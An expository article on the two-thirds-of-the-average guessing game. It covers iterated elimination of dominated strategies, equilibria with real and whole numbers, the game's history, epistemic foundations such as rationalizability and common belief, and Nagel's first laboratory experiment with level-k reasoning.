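# Iterated elimination of dominated strategies and the two-thirds-of-the-average game

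## The game and how elimination leads to zero

In the two-thirds-of-the-average game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists also call it the "guessing game" or the "beauty contest". Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, use it to teach iterated elimination of dominated strategies. This method removes the choices that other choices make pointless, then repeats the process with those left until no more can be removed. In this game, only zero remains. Real players guess far above zero, at least the first time, and Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, attribute the game's popularity at least partly to that gap.

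### The rules

Each player writes down a number, the guess, without seeing what the others write. The organiser averages all the guesses and multiplies the average by a fraction *p*, the multiplier, which everyone knows in advance. The result is the target:

target = *p* × (sum of all guesses) ÷ (number of players)

The closest guess wins a fixed prize, players who tie for closest split it equally, and everyone else gets nothing. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) set out these rules for the first laboratory study of the game. In the standard version, *p* is two thirds.

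Suppose five people guess 5, 22, 33, 50 and 90. The average is 40 and the target is 26.7, so the player who guessed 22 wins. The player who guessed 33 wins nothing, despite being only slightly further from the target.

A player's own guess counts towards the average, so changing the guess also moves the target a little. The prize depends only on being closer to the target than everyone else, so a guess that misses by 20 earns the full prize if every other guess misses by more.

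### Strategies, best responses and dominance

A strategy is a plan for playing the game. Here it is either a single guess or a rule for drawing the guess at random from several numbers. Game theorists call such a rule a mixed strategy.

A best response is the choice that does best against what a player believes the others will do. Take ten players, one of whom believes that the other nine will all guess 50. If she guesses 33, the average is 48.3 and the target 32.2, and she wins alone. But she would also win alone with 12 (target 30.8) or with 49, because the other nine are all stuck at 50. Strictly speaking, every guess from about 11.6 up to just under 50 is a best response to that belief. Researchers usually mean something narrower by the term, the guess that lands on the target itself. With *N* players, and a belief that the others will average *m*, that guess is

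*p*(*N* − 1)*m* ÷ (*N* − *p*)

which comes to 32.6 for sixteen players and an expected average of 50. Simply taking two thirds of 50 gives 33.3. The correction shrinks as the group grows, and Nagel found no indication that her subjects tried to compute it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If ten players all guess 30, they share the prize, but any one of them could win all of it by guessing 29 instead, so this is not an equilibrium. If all ten guess zero, they also share the prize, but a player who switches to 15 raises the target only to 1 and misses it by 14, while the other nine miss it by 1. No player can gain by switching, so everyone guessing zero is an equilibrium.

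Dominance compares two strategies regardless of what a player believes. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, whatever the other players do. A guess of 66.7 weakly dominates a guess of 70. If all nine opponents guess 75, both 66.7 and 70 would win. If they all guess 68, 66.7 wins and 70 loses. If they all guess 10, both lose.

Strict dominance is more demanding because the better strategy must do better against every possible combination of opposing choices. No single guess in this game does that against any other. For instance, when everyone else guesses zero, all positive guesses earn nothing. But a mixed strategy can strictly dominate a guess. If only whole numbers are allowed and there are at least three players, guessing 99 nine times in ten and otherwise a random lower number strictly dominates guessing 100. Whenever 100 would earn something,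 it would be tied with other guesses of 100, and 99 would have won the whole prize. Whenever 100 would earn nothing, some lower number would have earned something, and the mixed strategy has a chance of picking it. The mixed strategy therefore has higher expected winnings in every case.

### Striking out guesses, round by round

The usual elimination argument begins with the highest possible guess, 100. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. As Nagel notes, 66.7 therefore weakly dominates every higher guess.

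A player who lowers her guess also lowers the target. If she moves from a number above 66.7 down to 66.7, the target falls by only a fraction of her move. That fraction is *p* divided by the number of players, so it is never more than a third. Her distance from the target therefore shrinks by more than the distance of any rival below 66.7. Any rival above 66.7 is now further from the target than she is, since the target lies below them both. If a rival was at exactly 66.7, her old guess was already losing to that rival. The move never hurts her, and in some cases it wins her the prize.

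One round of elimination is one pass of striking out every strategy dominated among those still left. After the first round the highest guess left is 66.7. If nobody guesses more than that, the average cannot exceed 66.7 and the target cannot exceed two thirds of it, which is 44.4. The same comparison now works one storey down, with 44.4 weakly dominating everything between 44.4 and 66.7. Another round brings the ceiling to 29.6, and after *k* rounds it stands at

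100 × (2/3)^*k*

| Round of elimination | Highest guess left, *p* = 2/3 | Highest guess left, *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 25 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

With a multiplier of two thirds, the ceiling drops below 1 at the twelfth round. This takes seven rounds with a multiplier of one half and forty-four with 0.9. No finite number of rounds brings the ceiling to zero, but every positive guess is eventually eliminated. With a multiplier of two thirds, a guess of 0.01 is eliminated at the twenty-third round. Zero is the only number that no round removes, and in that sense the elimination ends there.

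The figures in the table are slightly too high because each player's own guess enters the average. If everyone else guesses 100, a player who guesses 66.7 is still above the target. In a group of sixteen, the first round could eliminate every guess above 65.2, by the best-response formula given earlier. Most accounts ignore this correction, which changes only how quickly elimination approaches zero.

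Each round of elimination also depends on the one before. A player has reason to rule out numbers above 44.4 only if they expect the others to have ruled out numbers above 66.7, and continuing all the way to zero requires common knowledge of rationality.

### Zero as the only equilibrium

Zero can also be reached without rounds of elimination. In *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, Bühren and Frank (2009) ask readers to imagine that they and everybody else guess the same number *x*, and to consider whether they would want to stick to it. They would only if *x* is zero.

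That test covers only cases in which all the players guess the same number, and a full proof has to rule out the others too. Nagel does this in a footnote. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which at least one player guesses more than zero. Let *k* be the highest guess. The average cannot exceed *k*, so the target, at two thirds of the average, lies below *k*. If a player who guessed *k* is losing, he can move down to the guess that lands on the target, which gives him at least a share of the prize. If he is winning, he must be sharing the prize with others who also guessed *k*, because a lone highest guess never wins, and by lowering his guess slightly he can have the whole prize. Either way he gains by changing only his own guess, so this cannot be an equilibrium. Nagel also covers players who choose at random, by letting *k* be the highest number that anyone picks with positive probability.

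The elimination argument works only when the multiplier *p* is below 1. When *p* = 1 and there are more than two players, everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. When *p* is above 1, elimination cannot start because the target can be 100 or higher, and Nagel notes that no strategy is dominated. Everyone choosing zero and everyone choosing 100 are then both equilibria, provided the number of players is more than twice *p*.

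### Why weak dominance has to do the work

A guess of 80 can be a best response to a player's beliefs, though those beliefs may be foolish. If a player in a group of ten is convinced that the other nine will all guess 85, she expects 80 to win her the whole prize, and no other guess could win her more. The elimination argument against 80 is only that 66.7 would do just as well if she is right, and better if she is wrong in certain ways. Nagel therefore claims only that excluding the numbers above 66.7 does a rational player no harm.

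The distinction affects whether elimination leads to zero. Seel and Tsakas show that if real numbers are allowed and we eliminate only guesses that are not a best response to any belief, the first round removes only 100 and the second removes nothing, so the process stops there. Every guess below 100 is a best response to the belief that everyone else will choose a particular, slightly higher number. López (2001), in *On p-Beauty Contest Integer Games*, had already concluded that strict dominance does not help narrow down the guesses in this game, though he did not make the exception for 100.

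The successive upper bounds of 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6 depend on players avoiding weakly dominated guesses, which is a stronger requirement than playing a best response to some belief. Weak dominance is needed because the closest guess wins a single prize, and the winner receives the same prize however far that guess is from the target. If players instead lost money in proportion to the square of their distance from the target, a guess of 80 would be strictly worse than 66.7 in every case, and strict dominance would be enough.

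Seel and Tsakas take the point as a warning to teachers, and they call the informal argument inappropriate for working out what the standard theory predicts. Their criticism seems fair when applied to the textbook claim that rationality alone rules out high guesses. However, everyone choosing zero is still the only equilibrium when guesses can be real numbers, and López states that eliminating weakly dominated guesses in any order leads to it.

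### The game with whole numbers

Many organisers ask for whole numbers only, which looks like a harmless convenience. It adds a second equilibrium.

Suppose everyone guesses 1 and one player considers dropping to 0. With three players, the drop lowers the average to 2/3 and the target to 0.44. Zero is closer to that target than 1 is, so the player who dropped wins the whole prize, and everyone choosing 1 is not an equilibrium. With four players, the same move lowers the average to 3/4 and the target to exactly 0.5. All four players are equally close and still share the prize, so the player gains nothing by dropping. With five players, the target is 0.53, so the four who stayed at 1 win and the player who dropped loses her share. Moving up from 1 never helps, since the target is below 1. Everyone choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium with four or more players.

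The other whole numbers fail. If everybody guesses 2, a player who drops to 1 leaves the target below 1.5, and so closer to her than to the rest, however large the group is. López works out the general condition. All choosing the same whole number *x* above zero is an equilibrium exactly when

*x* ≤ (1 − 2*p*/*N*) ÷ (2(1 − *p*))

For *p* = 2/3, the right-hand side is 0.83 with three players and 1 with four, and it rises towards 1.5 as the group grows, so it never reaches 2. Other multipliers allow more equilibria. With seven players and a multiplier of 0.9, everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium if that number is 0, 1, 2 or 3. As the multiplier approaches 1, this becomes true of every whole number in the range. López also gives an example with three players and a multiplier of 5/6, where it is also an equilibrium for each player to toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1.

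Elimination also works differently here. Because there is now a next number down, strict dominance can eliminate some numbers, but Seel and Tsakas prove that it removes at most one per round. The first round removes 100 but not 99, which is a best response to everybody else guessing 100. Once 100 is gone, the second round removes 99, the third removes 98, and so on. With four or more players, elimination stops after ninety-nine rounds, leaving 0 and 1. With three players, a hundredth round removes 1.

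With five or more players, weak dominance cannot eliminate 1 either, because 1 is the only best response when everyone else guesses 1. Once only 0 and 1 remain, 1 wins if fewer than a quarter of the players guess 0, and 0 wins if more than a quarter do. A player who has completed the elimination therefore still has to guess which of the two her opponents will choose. With four players, 0 never does worse than 1, so weak dominance does eliminate 1.

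López points out that real experiments can hardly avoid this, because experimenters must round the average and the target. A game played to one decimal place from 0 to 100 is equivalent to the whole-number game from 0 to 1,000. By his calculation, Nagel's experiment, which rounded to one decimal place, had two equilibria, one with everyone choosing 0 and the other with everyone choosing 0.1. This matters little in practice, since the second equilibrium is always one step above zero and approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

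### Where the game came from

The nickname "beauty contest" comes from a passage about the stock market in Keynes's *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936). Keynes likened professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came nearest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win therefore ignores her own taste, and even her estimate of the general taste. In the passage, which Bühren and Frank reprint, Keynes calls "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be" the third degree. He believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

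Nagel treats Keynes's beauty contest as a game with a multiplier of 1, which makes it a poor way to measure how many steps ahead people think. If a player expects an average of 50, the best response is 50, and the best response to that is also 50, so a player who has thought ten steps ahead makes the same guess as one who has thought one step ahead. With a multiplier of two thirds, each additional step leads to a lower guess.

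Alain Ledoux, the editor of the French puzzle magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, ran the two-thirds-of-the-average game in 1981 to separate some 4,000 readers who had tied in a puzzle competition. He asked them for a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average would win. Seel and Tsakas give the number of players as 2,898. For a long time the literature credited the game to Hervé Moulin, a game theorist who had used it in a textbook for social scientists to illustrate the elimination of weakly dominated strategies. López (2001), for example, says that Moulin introduced it in 1986.

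In Ledoux's version, each round of elimination lowers the highest remaining number by a third, and after about fifty rounds only 1, the lowest number allowed, is left. His readers were all successful puzzle-solvers who knew that their rivals were too, but their choices averaged nearly 135 million, which put the target at about 9 per cent of the maximum.

Ledoux's role in the game's history became known by accident. He was one of more than 6,000 chess players who played the game online in 2009 at the invitation of Bühren and Frank. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (Bühren, Frank and Nagel, 2012) describes him as the game's forgotten inventor.

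Nagel learned of the game as a student, when the French economist Roger Guesnerie played it with his game theory class as a demonstration. She then ran laboratory experiments with it.

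## What each round of elimination assumes about the other players

Whether a player should act on the result of iterated elimination depends on what she thinks the others will guess, which in turn depends on what she thinks they believe about everybody else. Epistemic game theory studies these layered beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces the field to 1979 and places its rise in the 1980s. The field's best-known theorem links each round of elimination to one further layer of belief.

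That theorem is about strict dominance. It does not apply directly when only the closest guess wins, because most of the guesses that players eliminate are then only weakly dominated. It is easiest to start with a version of the game in which every eliminated guess is strictly dominated, and then return to the version with a single prize.

### Paying players by their distance from the target

Ballester, Vorsatz and Ponti (2023), in *Uncovering seeds*, analyse a version of the game in which the organiser gives each player a fixed sum and deducts an amount proportional to the square of her distance from the target. Missing by 20 costs four times as much as missing by 10, and a player no longer profits from other people's larger errors.

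If the others average *m* and she guesses *x*, her distance from the target is

(1 − *p*/*N*) × (*x* − *bm*), where *b* = *p*(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* − *p*)

The distance is zero only when she guesses *b* times the others' average, as in the best-response formula given earlier, so no other guess is a best response here. For ten players and a multiplier of two thirds, *b* is 0.643, so a player who expects the others to average 50 should guess 32.1. If she is unsure what they will average, she should guess 0.643 times the average she expects. Her uncertainty raises her expected loss by the same amount whatever she guesses.

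The others cannot average more than 100, so her best response is never above 64.3. Whatever the others do, a guess of 64.3 is closer to her best response than a guess of 80, and so gives her a smaller loss. The same is true of every other guess above 64.3, so 64.3 strictly dominates them all. If nobody guesses above 64.3, the same argument shows that 41.3 strictly dominates everything between 41.3 and 64.3. After *k* rounds the ceiling is 100 × 0.643^*k*, slightly below the usual figures because *b* accounts for the player's own guess.

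No round could remove more than this, because every guess from 0 to 64.3 is the best response to some average between 0 and 100.

### One more belief for each round

A rational player plays a best response to some belief about the other players, even if that belief is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats other people's choices, like natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world that a person has beliefs about. Rationality in this sense is enough only for the first round. If Ann, one of the ten players, is rational, she will not guess above 64.3, but she may well guess 60, because she may expect the others to average 93.

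To rule out 60, Ann must believe that the others are rational too. She then expects nobody to guess above 64.3, so her own guess cannot exceed 41.3. For the third round, she must also believe that the others have made this calculation, which they will do only if they believe that everyone is rational.

| Round of elimination | What Ann must satisfy, in addition to the rows above | Her highest possible guess |
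|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is rational | 64.3 |
| 2 | She believes the others are rational | 41.3 |
| 3 | She believes the others believe everyone is rational | 26.6 |
| 4 | She believes the others believe that everyone believes everyone is rational | 17.1 |

Seel and Tsakas give the general rule that a strategy survives *k* rounds of strict elimination if and only if a player can rationally choose it under (*k* − 1)-fold belief in rationality. The first round requires only that the player is rational, and each later round requires one more layer of belief.

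The same rule can be applied in reverse, starting from a guess. Suppose Ann guesses 20. To be rational, she must expect the others to average 31.1, which is 20 divided by 0.643. If she thinks they are rational, she must think they expect an average of 48.4. If she also thinks they regard one another as rational, she must think they believe others expect an average of 75.3. At the next link, someone would have to expect an average of 117, which is impossible because guesses cannot exceed 100. Ann can therefore guess 20 while holding two layers of belief in rationality but not three, which matches the elimination of 20 in the fourth round. From any positive guess, the expectations grow by more than half at each link and eventually pass 100, so only a guess of zero can be justified through any number of layers.

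### Belief, common belief and common knowledge

All ten players can be rational and believe that everyone is rational without anyone guessing close to zero. For example, each might guess 40 because she expects the others to average 62.2. A rational player could guess 62.2 only if she expected the others to average 96.8, which is higher than any group of rational players would average. Each player therefore considers the others rational but thinks that they expect irrational behaviour. She is wrong, since the others are reasoning exactly as she is. Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, gives a similar two-player example, in which each player is rational and believes the other is, but neither believes that the other believes that both are.

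Common belief in rationality closes this gap. It means that everybody believes all the players are rational, everybody believes that everybody believes this, and so on without end. In the squared-distance game, a rational player whose beliefs include every layer must guess zero. Her choice depends on her own beliefs, so she must guess zero even if the others don't hold the beliefs she attributes to them.

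Common knowledge has the same endless layers as common belief but requires more, because people can only know what is true. Suppose nine players are rational and convinced, at every layer, that all ten are. They guess zero. The tenth is careless and guesses 80. The average is 8, the target is 5.3, and the nine all lose some money because they acted rationally on a mistaken belief. If they had known that everyone was rational, the tenth player could not have guessed 80. Accounts of the game usually mention common knowledge, as the first statement of the elimination argument above did, but rationality and common belief in rationality are enough to determine the players' choices.

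### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that, in a game with finitely many players and strategies, rational players with common belief in rationality can choose exactly the strategies that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is eliminated if a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

The idea goes back to Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, which were written independently and appeared in the same 1984 issue of *Econometrica*. Seel and Tsakas credit the formal result to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and to Tan and Werlang (1988).

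In one half of the proof, Bonanno shows by induction on the rounds that such players never choose an eliminated strategy. A rational player does not choose a strictly dominated strategy, so nobody chooses anything that the first round removes. Under common belief in rationality, everyone believes this, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Now suppose the same is true of the first *m* rounds, and consider a strategy that the next round removes. Some other strategy does better against every combination of surviving choices, and the player considers only those combinations possible, so choosing the removed strategy would be irrational. The claim therefore holds for *m* + 1 rounds, and by induction for all of them.

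The other half has to show that a player could have reason to choose each surviving strategy. It rests on Pearce's result that a strategy is a best response to some belief if nothing strictly dominates it. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives a geometric proof for two players. Each alternative to an undominated strategy *s* has a list of how much more or less than *s* it would earn against each of the opponent's choices. No list contains only positive numbers, because an alternative with such a list would dominate *s*. Since players may mix strategies, any weighted average of two lists is the list of another available alternative, so the lists form a convex set. This set does not touch the region where every entry is positive, so a flat plane must separate the two. The plane's coefficients, rescaled to add up to 1, can serve as probabilities for the opponent's choices. Under these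 probabilities, no alternative has higher expected earnings than *s*, so *s* is a best response to that belief.

When elimination stops, each surviving strategy is a best response to a belief that involves only surviving strategies. We can imagine one character for each survivor, who plays that strategy and holds the belief that supports it. He attributes every choice he expects from an opponent to the character who plays it. All the characters are rational, and each believes that he faces only characters from this group. So each believes that the others are rational, believes that they believe it, and so on at every layer. Game theorists call these characters types, a device John Harsanyi introduced. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, stress that types are not real-world objects and only represent the layers of belief that a real player might have.

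In the single-prize game with whole numbers and at least five players, 0 and 1 survive elimination. Two types of player are enough to support these guesses. One guesses 0, the other guesses 1, and each expects everyone else to be of his own type.

With three or more players, the strategies that survive can depend on which beliefs players may hold about their opponents. Bernheim required a player to treat her opponents' choices as independent, which can rule out strategies that strict dominance leaves in place. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, argue against this restriction because, even if two opponents choose independently, a player who is unsure how people in general approach such games will learn something about one of them from what the other does. The dispute does not affect the guessing game. Seel and Tsakas prove that independent and correlated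 beliefs allow the same guesses when there is a single prize, and in the squared-distance version only the expected average matters.

The squared-distance game has infinitely many possible guesses, so the finite theorem does not cover it. Bernheim's results do, because they require only that each player choose from a closed, bounded range and that payoffs change continuously with the choices. The single-prize game does not meet the continuity condition, since a tiny change in a guess can reduce a player's payoff from the full prize to zero.

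### Rationalizable guesses and Nash equilibrium

Bernheim called a strategy rationalizable if a player can justify it by an endless chain of beliefs, which Ann could not do for her guess of 20. The player's choice must be a best response to what she expects the others to do, the choices she expects from them must be best responses to something they might expect, and so on. He proposed that rationality in games requires no more than this. Nash equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs to be correct, and he saw no reason why people who choose without knowing what the others will choose should meet that condition.

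In an example borrowed from Thomas Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. New Yorkers tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. Suppose a New Yorker and a tourist each wrongly believe the other belongs to their own group. Each goes where they expect to find the other, and each can justify the choice by what they believe the other will do, what they believe the other believes, and so on without limit. Both choices are therefore rationalizable, but the two people do not meet, so their choices are not an equilibrium.

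A game with only one equilibrium can still have other rationalizable choices. With a single prize and real-number guesses, zero is the only equilibrium guess, but Seel and Tsakas found that every guess below 100 is rationalizable. Bernheim shows that, apart from exceptional cases, ruling out those other choices also requires the equilibrium to be stable, meaning that players who keep replacing their choices with best responses end up at the equilibrium from any starting point.

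The squared-distance game passes this test when the multiplier is two thirds. Each best response is 0.643 times the expected average, so repeated best responses lead to zero from any starting point. Only zero survives elimination, and it is also the only equilibrium. The result is different when the multiplier is above 1. With sixteen players and a multiplier of 4/3, *b* is 1.36. A guess of 50 is then a best response to an expected average of 36.7, which is a best response to 26.9, and the chain can continue forever because the numbers shrink and never leave the permitted range. Every guess is therefore rationalizable, though the only equilibria are everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100. Seel and Tsakas find that every guess is also rationalizable in the single-prize game with the same multiplier and group size. They call such settings the "experimenter's nightmare", because no guess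 can count as evidence against the theory.

Ballester and colleagues prove that rationalizability and equilibrium agree in a wider family of squared-distance games, where each player may have a different target and targets may include fixed numbers. Whenever such a game has a unique equilibrium, iterated elimination leads to it. In one of their examples, the first player's target is the average of 10 and the second player's guess, and the second player's target is the average of 40 and the first player's guess. Starting from 0 to 100, the first round leaves the first player with 5 to 55 and the second with 20 to 70. The second round leaves the first player with 15 to 40 and the second with 22.5 to 47.5. Further rounds narrow these ranges from both sides toward the equilibrium, where the first player guesses 20 and the second guesses 30.

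These games are unusual. Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude from the general theory that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour, and that other explanations, such as learning from experience, may often be more convincing.

### When only the closest guess wins

For the ordinary game, the theorem gives much weaker limits on guesses than the familiar ceilings. In the whole-number version, strict dominance removes only one number per round, so 67 survives until the thirty-fourth. Ruling out 67 therefore takes thirty-three layers of belief in rationality, compared with none in the usual account. A player can guess 67 because she expects everyone else to guess 68, and she can suppose that they do so because they expect 69, and so on up to 100.

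With real numbers, the chain can continue in ever smaller steps and never reach 100. Bernheim discusses a similar case, credited to Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, but a player can justify 1,000 by expecting her opponent to name 1,001, and justify that expectation by supposing that her opponent expects 1,002. Bernheim thought such choices untenable, though not irrational. They make sense only for someone certain that her opponent will not name a low number, and such certainty is implausible.

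Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) point out in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* that a rational player may be indifferent between a weakly dominated strategy and the one that dominates it if she gives zero probability to the cases where they differ. This suggests assuming that players are cautious as well as rational. A cautious player gives every combination of the others' choices some probability, however small, so she always prefers the dominating strategy and never guesses above 66.7.

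The difficulty comes in the second round, which requires a cautious player to disregard guesses above 66.7 even though she gives every guess some probability. Suppose there are ten players and she is nearly certain that the other nine will all guess 65. Both 44.4 and 60 would then win, so her choice between them depends on cases she considers unlikely. She wins with 44.4 and loses with 60 if one opponent guesses 50 and the other eight still guess 65. The reverse is true if those eight guess 100 instead. The first round has supposedly ruled out guesses of 100, but she still gives them some probability, and if she thinks the second case is likelier than the first, she should prefer 60. The second round is justified only if she treats guesses above 66.7 as possible but infinitely less likely than the rest. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, the procedure implicitly assumes that the longer a strategy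 survives, the likelier players think it is, and that each extra round makes it infinitely likelier than the strategies already removed.

In some games, the order in which players eliminate weakly dominated strategies also affects the result. Apt gives a small example, in which each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
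| **Top** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Left weakly dominates both Middle and Right. Eliminating both at once leaves the row player indifferent between Top and Bottom, so elimination stops. Eliminating only Right makes Top weakly dominate Bottom, and elimination continues to Top and Left. Eliminating only Middle makes Bottom weakly dominate Top, and the row player ends up at Bottom. In finite games, eliminating strictly dominated strategies gives the same result in any order.

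The usual remedy is to remove all weakly dominated strategies of all players in each round. Bicchieri and Schulte defend it as the correct account of players who reason in common about caution. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that it fixes the order but gives players no reason to hold the beliefs it requires. In their view, the only well-motivated way to add weak dominance is to use it for a single round and then continue with strict dominance. Dekel and Siniscalchi report that this procedure corresponds exactly to "almost common belief" that players are rational and rule nothing out. In the whole-number guessing game, it lowers the highest remaining guess to about two thirds of 100 in the first round, and by at most one in each later round. The familiar drop from 66.7 to 44.4 to 29.6 therefore depends on considerably stronger assumptions about players' beliefs.

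Pearce proposed another procedure for players who are known to be cautious as well as rational. It first eliminates strictly dominated strategies until none remain, then does one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies, and repeats the cycle. In the whole-number game with five or more players, it leaves 0 and 1, the same choices that survive strict dominance alone.

Hillas and Samet (2014) raise a further objection to iterated weak elimination. A strategy that players discard early, given their beliefs at the time, may no longer be weakly dominated given their final beliefs. The guessing game shows part of this problem. Players discard 80 because 66.7 sometimes does better, but once everyone is expected to guess zero, 66.7 loses that advantage because both guesses earn nothing. Guessing 80 is still ruled out, because zero is strictly better than either. The standard argument therefore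 reaches a sound equilibrium, but it requires more than common belief in rationality. Paying by squared distance removes the difficulty, because every step is then strict and the theorem's conditions are enough.

### What a guess reveals about its author

A rational player who doubts the others should often guess above zero. If Ann expects them to average 30 in the squared-distance game, her best response is 19.3. If she is right, that guess hits the target, while zero would miss it by 18. Bernheim quotes a similar point from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, that departing from equilibrium may be rational for a player whose opponent might be irrational. Bernheim also asks readers to imagine playing against him and consider whether they would trust him to choose the equilibrium strategy, which he regards as a question of psychology.

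Doubts higher up the chain have less effect. Bernheim proved that when choices and payoffs vary continuously, a player whose beliefs are consistent through enough layers will choose something close to a rationalizable strategy. In the squared-distance game with ten players, guesses up to 17.1 survive four rounds, but only guesses up to 1.2 survive ten. Bernheim doubted that real people reason through enough layers for his result to be of much practical use.

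High guesses are more informative than low ones. In the squared-distance game, the second round removes every guess above 41.3, so if Ann guesses 50, either she is not rational or she does not believe that all the others are. A guess of 5 survives six rounds, so it is compatible with five layers of belief in rationality, but also with none. Ann may expect an average of 7.8 because a friend told her that people guess low in this game, or she may have chosen 5 because she likes the number.

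Ballester and colleagues estimated how common such shallow low guesses are, using 1,146 guesses that Brañas-Garza, García-Muñoz and Hernán González had collected for a 2012 study. Their statistical model sorts players by how many steps of best response they take from a starting belief about how naive players guess, and it lets that belief vary between players. Players who took no steps or only one made about 70 per cent of the guesses below 5, while those who took eight or more made about 30 per cent. The split depends on the model, and Ballester and colleagues caution that data of this kind probably cannot distinguish between all the rules people might follow.

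## Nagel's student sessions: the first laboratory test

In her laboratory study, Nagel collected guesses from many people and varied the multiplier. Many guesses are better evidence of how players reason than a single guess, especially when the multiplier varies, because different ways of reasoning then lead to different numbers. She concluded that most players reason only one or two steps about the others' thinking, and that they do so by best response rather than by elimination.

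### Ten sessions with three multipliers

Nagel ran ten sessions, each with a different group of 15 to 18 students. The multiplier was 1/2 in three sessions (48 players), 2/3 in four (67 players) and 4/3 in the other three (51 players).

The players sat far apart in a large classroom so they could not talk to each other. Each had written instructions, a response card for every period and a sheet for explaining their guesses. Each group knew from the start that it would play four periods. After every period, the experimenter collected the cards and wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard, without names. The closest guess won 20 German marks, then about $13. Everyone also received 5 marks for turning up. A session took about 45 minutes.

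Nagel chose one half as a multiplier because it makes the arithmetic easy. With two thirds, she could check whether people start their reasoning from 50 or from 100. With 4/3, elimination cannot start, so it cannot explain people's guesses.

### The first guesses

| Multiplier | Average guess | Median guess | Multiplier × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27.1 | 17 | 13.5 |
| 2/3 | 36.7 | 33 | 24.5 |
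| 4/3 | 60.1 | 66 | 80.2 |

Nobody guessed zero in the first period when the multiplier was one half or two thirds, and only 6 per cent guessed below 10. A player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed it would have lost. In the four sessions with a multiplier of two thirds, the target was between 21.9 and 26.5, so the best guess was about 25.

Few players chose weakly dominated guesses. With a multiplier of two thirds, 10 per cent guessed above 67 and another 6 per cent guessed 66 or 67. With one half, 6 per cent guessed above 50 and 8 per cent guessed exactly 50. Random guessing would have put about a third of players above 67 in the first case and half above 50 in the second. Nagel suggested that players might deliberately rule out dominated guesses, or might start their reasoning from a number so low that they never consider them.

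Guesses were lower with a multiplier of 1/2 than with 2/3, and lower with 2/3 than with 4/3. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, so many players were using the multiplier in some way to choose their guesses.

### Steps of best response from 50

Nagel's explanation starts with a naive player who guesses 50. This could be the average guess of people who choose at random, or a number that stands out because it is in the middle. A slightly more sophisticated player expects the others to average 50 and guesses two thirds of that, which is 33.3. Another player expects everyone to reason this way and guesses 22.2. One more step leads to 14.8. After *k* steps, the guess is

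50 × *p*^*k*

Economists now call this the level-k model. A level-0 player chooses naively, and a level-k player best-responds as if everyone else were at level *k* − 1. In the later cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels.

| Level | Guess, *p* = 1/2 | Guess, *p* = 2/3 | Guess, *p* = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
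| 2 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 100 |

The last entry is 100 because the formula gives 118.5, which is outside the permitted range.

The levels correspond to the layers of belief in the previous section. A level-1 player plays a best response but expects the others to choose naively. A level-2 player believes the others also play best responses but expect naive choices. Each further level adds a layer of belief in rationality, and below the last layer is always a naive player. Common belief in rationality has no last layer, so it leads to zero, while every level-k player guesses a higher number.

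### Testing for clusters

If the model is right, guesses should cluster around the numbers in the table. The guesses cannot match those numbers exactly, because people nearly always choose whole numbers (only four first-period guesses in the experiment were not). Nagel therefore drew an interval around each predicted number, extending a quarter of a step in each direction. With a multiplier of two thirds, the intervals were 45–50 for level 0, 30–37 for level 1, 20–25 for level 2 and 13–16 for level 3. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between the intervals are about as wide as the intervals.

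When the multiplier was one half or two thirds, almost half of first-period guesses fell into the level-1 or level-2 interval, and few fell between the two intervals. Level 2 was the most common level with a multiplier of one half, at nearly 30 per cent of guesses, and accounted for about a quarter with two thirds. In each of the three conditions, only 6 to 10 per cent of players guessed at level 3 or beyond.

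To test whether this could be chance, she took only the guesses between level 0 and level 3 and compared the number inside the intervals with the number expected if guesses were spread evenly over that range. The actual number was significantly higher for all three multipliers. She considered this a stricter test than one using the whole range from 0 to 100, which would favor the model simply because few people guess high numbers.

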